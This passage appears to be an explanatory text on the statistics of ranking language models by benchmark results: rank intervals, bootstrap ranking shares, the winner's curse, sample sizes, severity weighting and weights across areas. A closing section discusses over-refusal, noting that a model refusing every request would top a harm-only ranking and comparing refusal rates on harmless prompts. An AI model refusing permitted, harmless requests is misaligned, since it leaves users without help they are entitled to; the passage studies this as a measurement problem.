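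The R package *csranks* (2024) computes these rank intervals, and *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the method to language models. The intervals tend to be less informative when the ranking is long. Mogstad and colleagues found narrow intervals when they ranked the 50 most populous US commuting zones, but the intervals were much less informative when they included every zone.

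A ranking also has to get the direction of each difference right, and Mogstad and colleagues point out that statisticians know little about how well stepwise procedures like Holm's control errors of direction. A cautious solution is to test both directions for every pair. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, do this with Holm's procedure. For five systems it means 20 one-sided tests instead of ten two-sided ones. The table shows what both versions give for BioDisclose, calculated from the published p-values, with rank 1 as the safest:

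| System | Rank from ten two-sided tests | Rank from 20 one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 | 5 |

Under the stricter version, the data are no longer enough to tell whether Claude Sonnet 5 is safer than GPT-5.6-Sol. Often a buyer only needs to know whether a model is among the best few. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into those certainly in the top K, those certainly outside it, and those that are unresolved. In the stricter column, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are among the three safest systems, Qwen is not, and Gemini and DeepSeek are unresolved.

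Rank intervals depend on the choice of unit as much as score intervals do. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate unit, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they used subjects as the units, the average differences were the same but the rank intervals widened, and three models could have ranked fourth.

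With enough prompts, a difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether it exceeds a margin chosen in advance, such as two points. The interval for GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini starts at 4.8 points, so a test of that pair alone would show that the lead exceeds two points, but not that it exceeds five.

### How often a model comes first

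Some studies bootstrap the ranking directly and report the share of resamples in which each model comes first. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this for a capability test in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*. They compared models trained on text with added grammar markers to models trained on text with meaningless pause markers. The best grammar model, TGTree, averaged 55.88% over 11 tasks, compared with 55.80% for the best pause model, Pause-2.

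Wang and colleagues resampled the 11 tasks, using the same ones for every model each time. They then repeated this without BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions:

| | TGTree | Pause-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 11 tasks | 55.88% | 55.80% |
| Share of resamples in first place | 52.18% | 42.27% |
| Average without BoolQ | 54.71% | 55.04% |
| Share of resamples in first place, without BoolQ | 27.00% | 67.30% |

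TGTree leads the other model by 0.08 points on the 11-task average but falls behind if BoolQ is dropped, because its 4.16-point lead on that task adds 0.38 points to the difference between the averages. The per-task differences give a paired t interval of about −1.4 to 1.6 points for the overall lead, so the study reasonably describes the two models as similar. The study's separate intervals for the two averages are each more than 14 points wide, mostly because some tasks are much harder than others for every model.

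TGTree had the highest average in 52.18% of the resampled sets of tasks. This share measures how much its lead depends on the selection of tasks, not the probability that TGTree is the best model. With only two models, the share roughly equals the probability that the leader is better if one assumes beforehand that all possible differences between them are equally likely. That assumption gives no special weight to the possibility that the models are practically tied.

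Bootstrapped ranks also mislead most when models are nearly tied. If two models have exactly the same true failure rate, each would come first in half of many fresh tests. But bootstrap resamples add new noise around the observed gap, as if that gap were the true one. If the observed gap is z standard errors, the leader comes first in a share Φ(z) of resamples, where Φ(z) is the share of the normal curve below z. For tied models, z follows a normal curve, so the share for either model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. In one test out of five, one of the two tied models will come first in more than 90% of resamples.

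A larger test doesn't fix this, because the distribution of z doesn't depend on the test's size. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that the bootstrap distribution of a rank generally fails to converge to the correct distribution when models are tied or nearly tied.

With many models, bootstrap rank intervals can miss a model's true rank. Suppose 100 models have almost identical failure rates. The safest model could easily finish in the middle of the observed ranking. It would then rarely beat all 99 others in a resample, so if errors are independent, its 95% bootstrap rank interval would run from about 9th to 92nd place and exclude its true rank of 1st. Mogstad and colleagues show that when models are exactly tied, the coverage of such intervals falls towards zero as the number of models grows.

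Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw m observations per resample, fewer than the n in the data. Smaller resamples are noisier, so small observed gaps look more like ties. This works in theory if m is large but only a small fraction of n, but the evaluator still has to choose m.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, applied the method to 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Two models tied for first place with 79.2%. These two came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the next model came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the leading tier. Each resample contained 268 of the 500 tasks. With resamples of that size, in about 8% of tests, one of two equally capable models would still come first in over 90% of resamples, so the shares are improved but not fully reliable.

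### The apparent winner

The model that ranks first on a benchmark is probably good, but its score probably also benefited from luck. Suppose five models each have a true failure rate of 10% and the test has 480 independent prompts. If the models' errors are independent of each other, the lowest of the five observed rates will be 8.4% on average. A correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors raises this average to 8.9%. The usual interval around the winner's score doesn't correct for this bias, because it is calculated as if the evaluator had chosen the model before seeing the results.

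Xu and colleagues estimate the size of this effect, known as the winner's curse, from the same resamples. For each resample, they take the top-ranked model's score and subtract that model's score on the full data. They average these differences and multiply by √(m/N), where N is the full number of tasks, because scores vary more by chance in smaller resamples. For the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the correction is 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

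They checked the method by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, using one half to rank the models and the other to score them again. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. An evaluator with enough prompts can avoid the problem more simply by retesting the winner on new ones. On BioDisclose, the effect on first place is probably small, because Claude Sonnet 5's lead is more than two and a half times its standard error.

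### How many prompts a comparison needs

Telling two low failure rates apart takes a large test. For independent prompts and separate samples, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For failure rates of 2% and 3%, the required sample is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291)/0.0001, or about 3,800 prompts per model.

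If both models answer the same prompts, D − (p₁ − p₂)² replaces the expression in square brackets, where D is the share of prompts on which exactly one of them fails. The saving depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts:

| Comparison | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 2% and 3%, separate prompts | 3,800 |
| 2% and 3%, shared prompts, half of the safer model's failures in common | 2,300 |
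| 2% and 3%, shared prompts, all of the safer model's failures in common | 780 |
| 2% and 3%, separate prompts, Bonferroni correction for ten pairs | 6,500 |
| 2% and 4%, separate prompts | 1,100 |
| 20% and 30%, separate prompts | 290 |

Related prompts raise these numbers. With GPT-5.6-Sol's design effect of 4.6, the 3,800 would become about 17,500. On BioDisclose, the paired standard error for GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini is 5.3 points, so the benchmark has 80% power only for differences of about 15 points or more. Detecting a five-point difference with the same power would take around 210 scenarios instead of 24.

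Miller used a similar formula to suggest that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. In the example behind that advice, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, but the example incorrectly uses a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12. With the correct variance, it takes about 730 questions.

Evaluators should also account for the correction they will apply when they choose a sample size. *Alignment Leaderboard* aims for 32 scenarios per behaviour, to give 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. This calculation is right for a single paired test, but with a Bonferroni correction for 66 pairs of models, the power on one behaviour would be only about 30%.

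### Rare failures and severe ones

Rankings become fragile when most models rarely fail. SORRY-Bench tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, and AIMS, a Stanford University lab that publishes data on many benchmarks, marks it as saturated. According to AIMS's *SORRY-Bench*, 8 of 31 models answered every item the same way. The test can't rank two models with perfect records against each other, even if one would fail ten times as often in wider use.

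BioDisclose's strictest threshold counts only complete procedures. Claude Sonnet 5 gave one such response in 480, GPT-5.6-Sol gave four and Gemini gave five, so second and third place differ by a single response.

That threshold also reverses the order of the bottom two systems. DeepSeek gave 28 complete procedures and Qwen 19, although Qwen had more failures at the main threshold, 307 to 236. The reversal may be due to chance, since the difference of 1.9 points has a standard error of about 1.4 even if one ignores the clustering and pairing. But the ranking can depend on how severe the failures are, which a single failure rate doesn't measure. Suppose a complete procedure is w times as harmful as a response with partial technical detail. DeepSeek's total harm is then 208 + 28w and Qwen's is 288 + 19w, so DeepSeek is worse if w is above about 9. Someone who worries mainly about complete procedures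 could reasonably choose such a weight.

A pass mark similarly hides how bad a model's failures are. *Alignment Leaderboard* scores each response from 1 to 5 and counts 4 and 5 as passes. A model that scores 5 on 90% of scenarios and 1 on the rest has a pass rate of 90% and an average of 4.6. A model that scores 5 on 88% and 3 on the rest has a lower pass rate, 88%, but a higher average, 4.76. The leaderboard publishes both figures, so readers can notice such cases.

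### Weights

An overall score depends on how much each part counts. BioDisclose gives its six areas equal weight because each has the same number of prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 has the lowest overall failure rate, but in one area it failed on 30.0% of prompts, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Over the other five areas combined, Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 5% and GPT-5.6-Sol on 23%. If that one area had more than about 53% of the total weight, GPT-5.6-Sol would rank as the safer system. Few people would weight the areas that way for general use, but a company that works only in that area might.

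The order of these two systems is therefore fairly robust to the weights, while the order of TGTree and Pause-2 depended on whether one task was included. Resampling prompts within each task doesn't reveal this dependence, because every resample keeps the same weights. Evaluators can check for it by dropping each task in turn and recomputing the ranking.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has a failure rate of 0% and would win any ranking based only on dangerous prompts. *Alignment Leaderboard* warns about this and describes the ideal as "appropriate calibration, not maximum refusal". XSTest was designed to detect the problem. According to AIMS's *XSTest*, the benchmark pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them, so a model can't do well by refusing both.

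Zhu and colleagues gave each system a 20-question check of biomedical knowledge, and all five scored between 85% and 100%, so none of them got its failure rate by refusing every question about biology. But a system that refused none of 20 harmless questions could still refuse up to about 17% of such questions in general, and questions that test knowledge may not resemble the requests that trigger unnecessary refusals.

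A fair comparison should report both the failure rate on dangerous requests and the refusal rate on harmless ones, with a paired interval for the difference in each. If one model is better on both, the choice is easy. Otherwise, it depends on how common dangerous requests are. Suppose model A fails on 2% of dangerous requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones that sound dangerous, while model B fails on 4% and refuses 3%. Among 100 dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous, model A would give two fewer unsafe responses than model B but refuse 1,700 more harmless requests.
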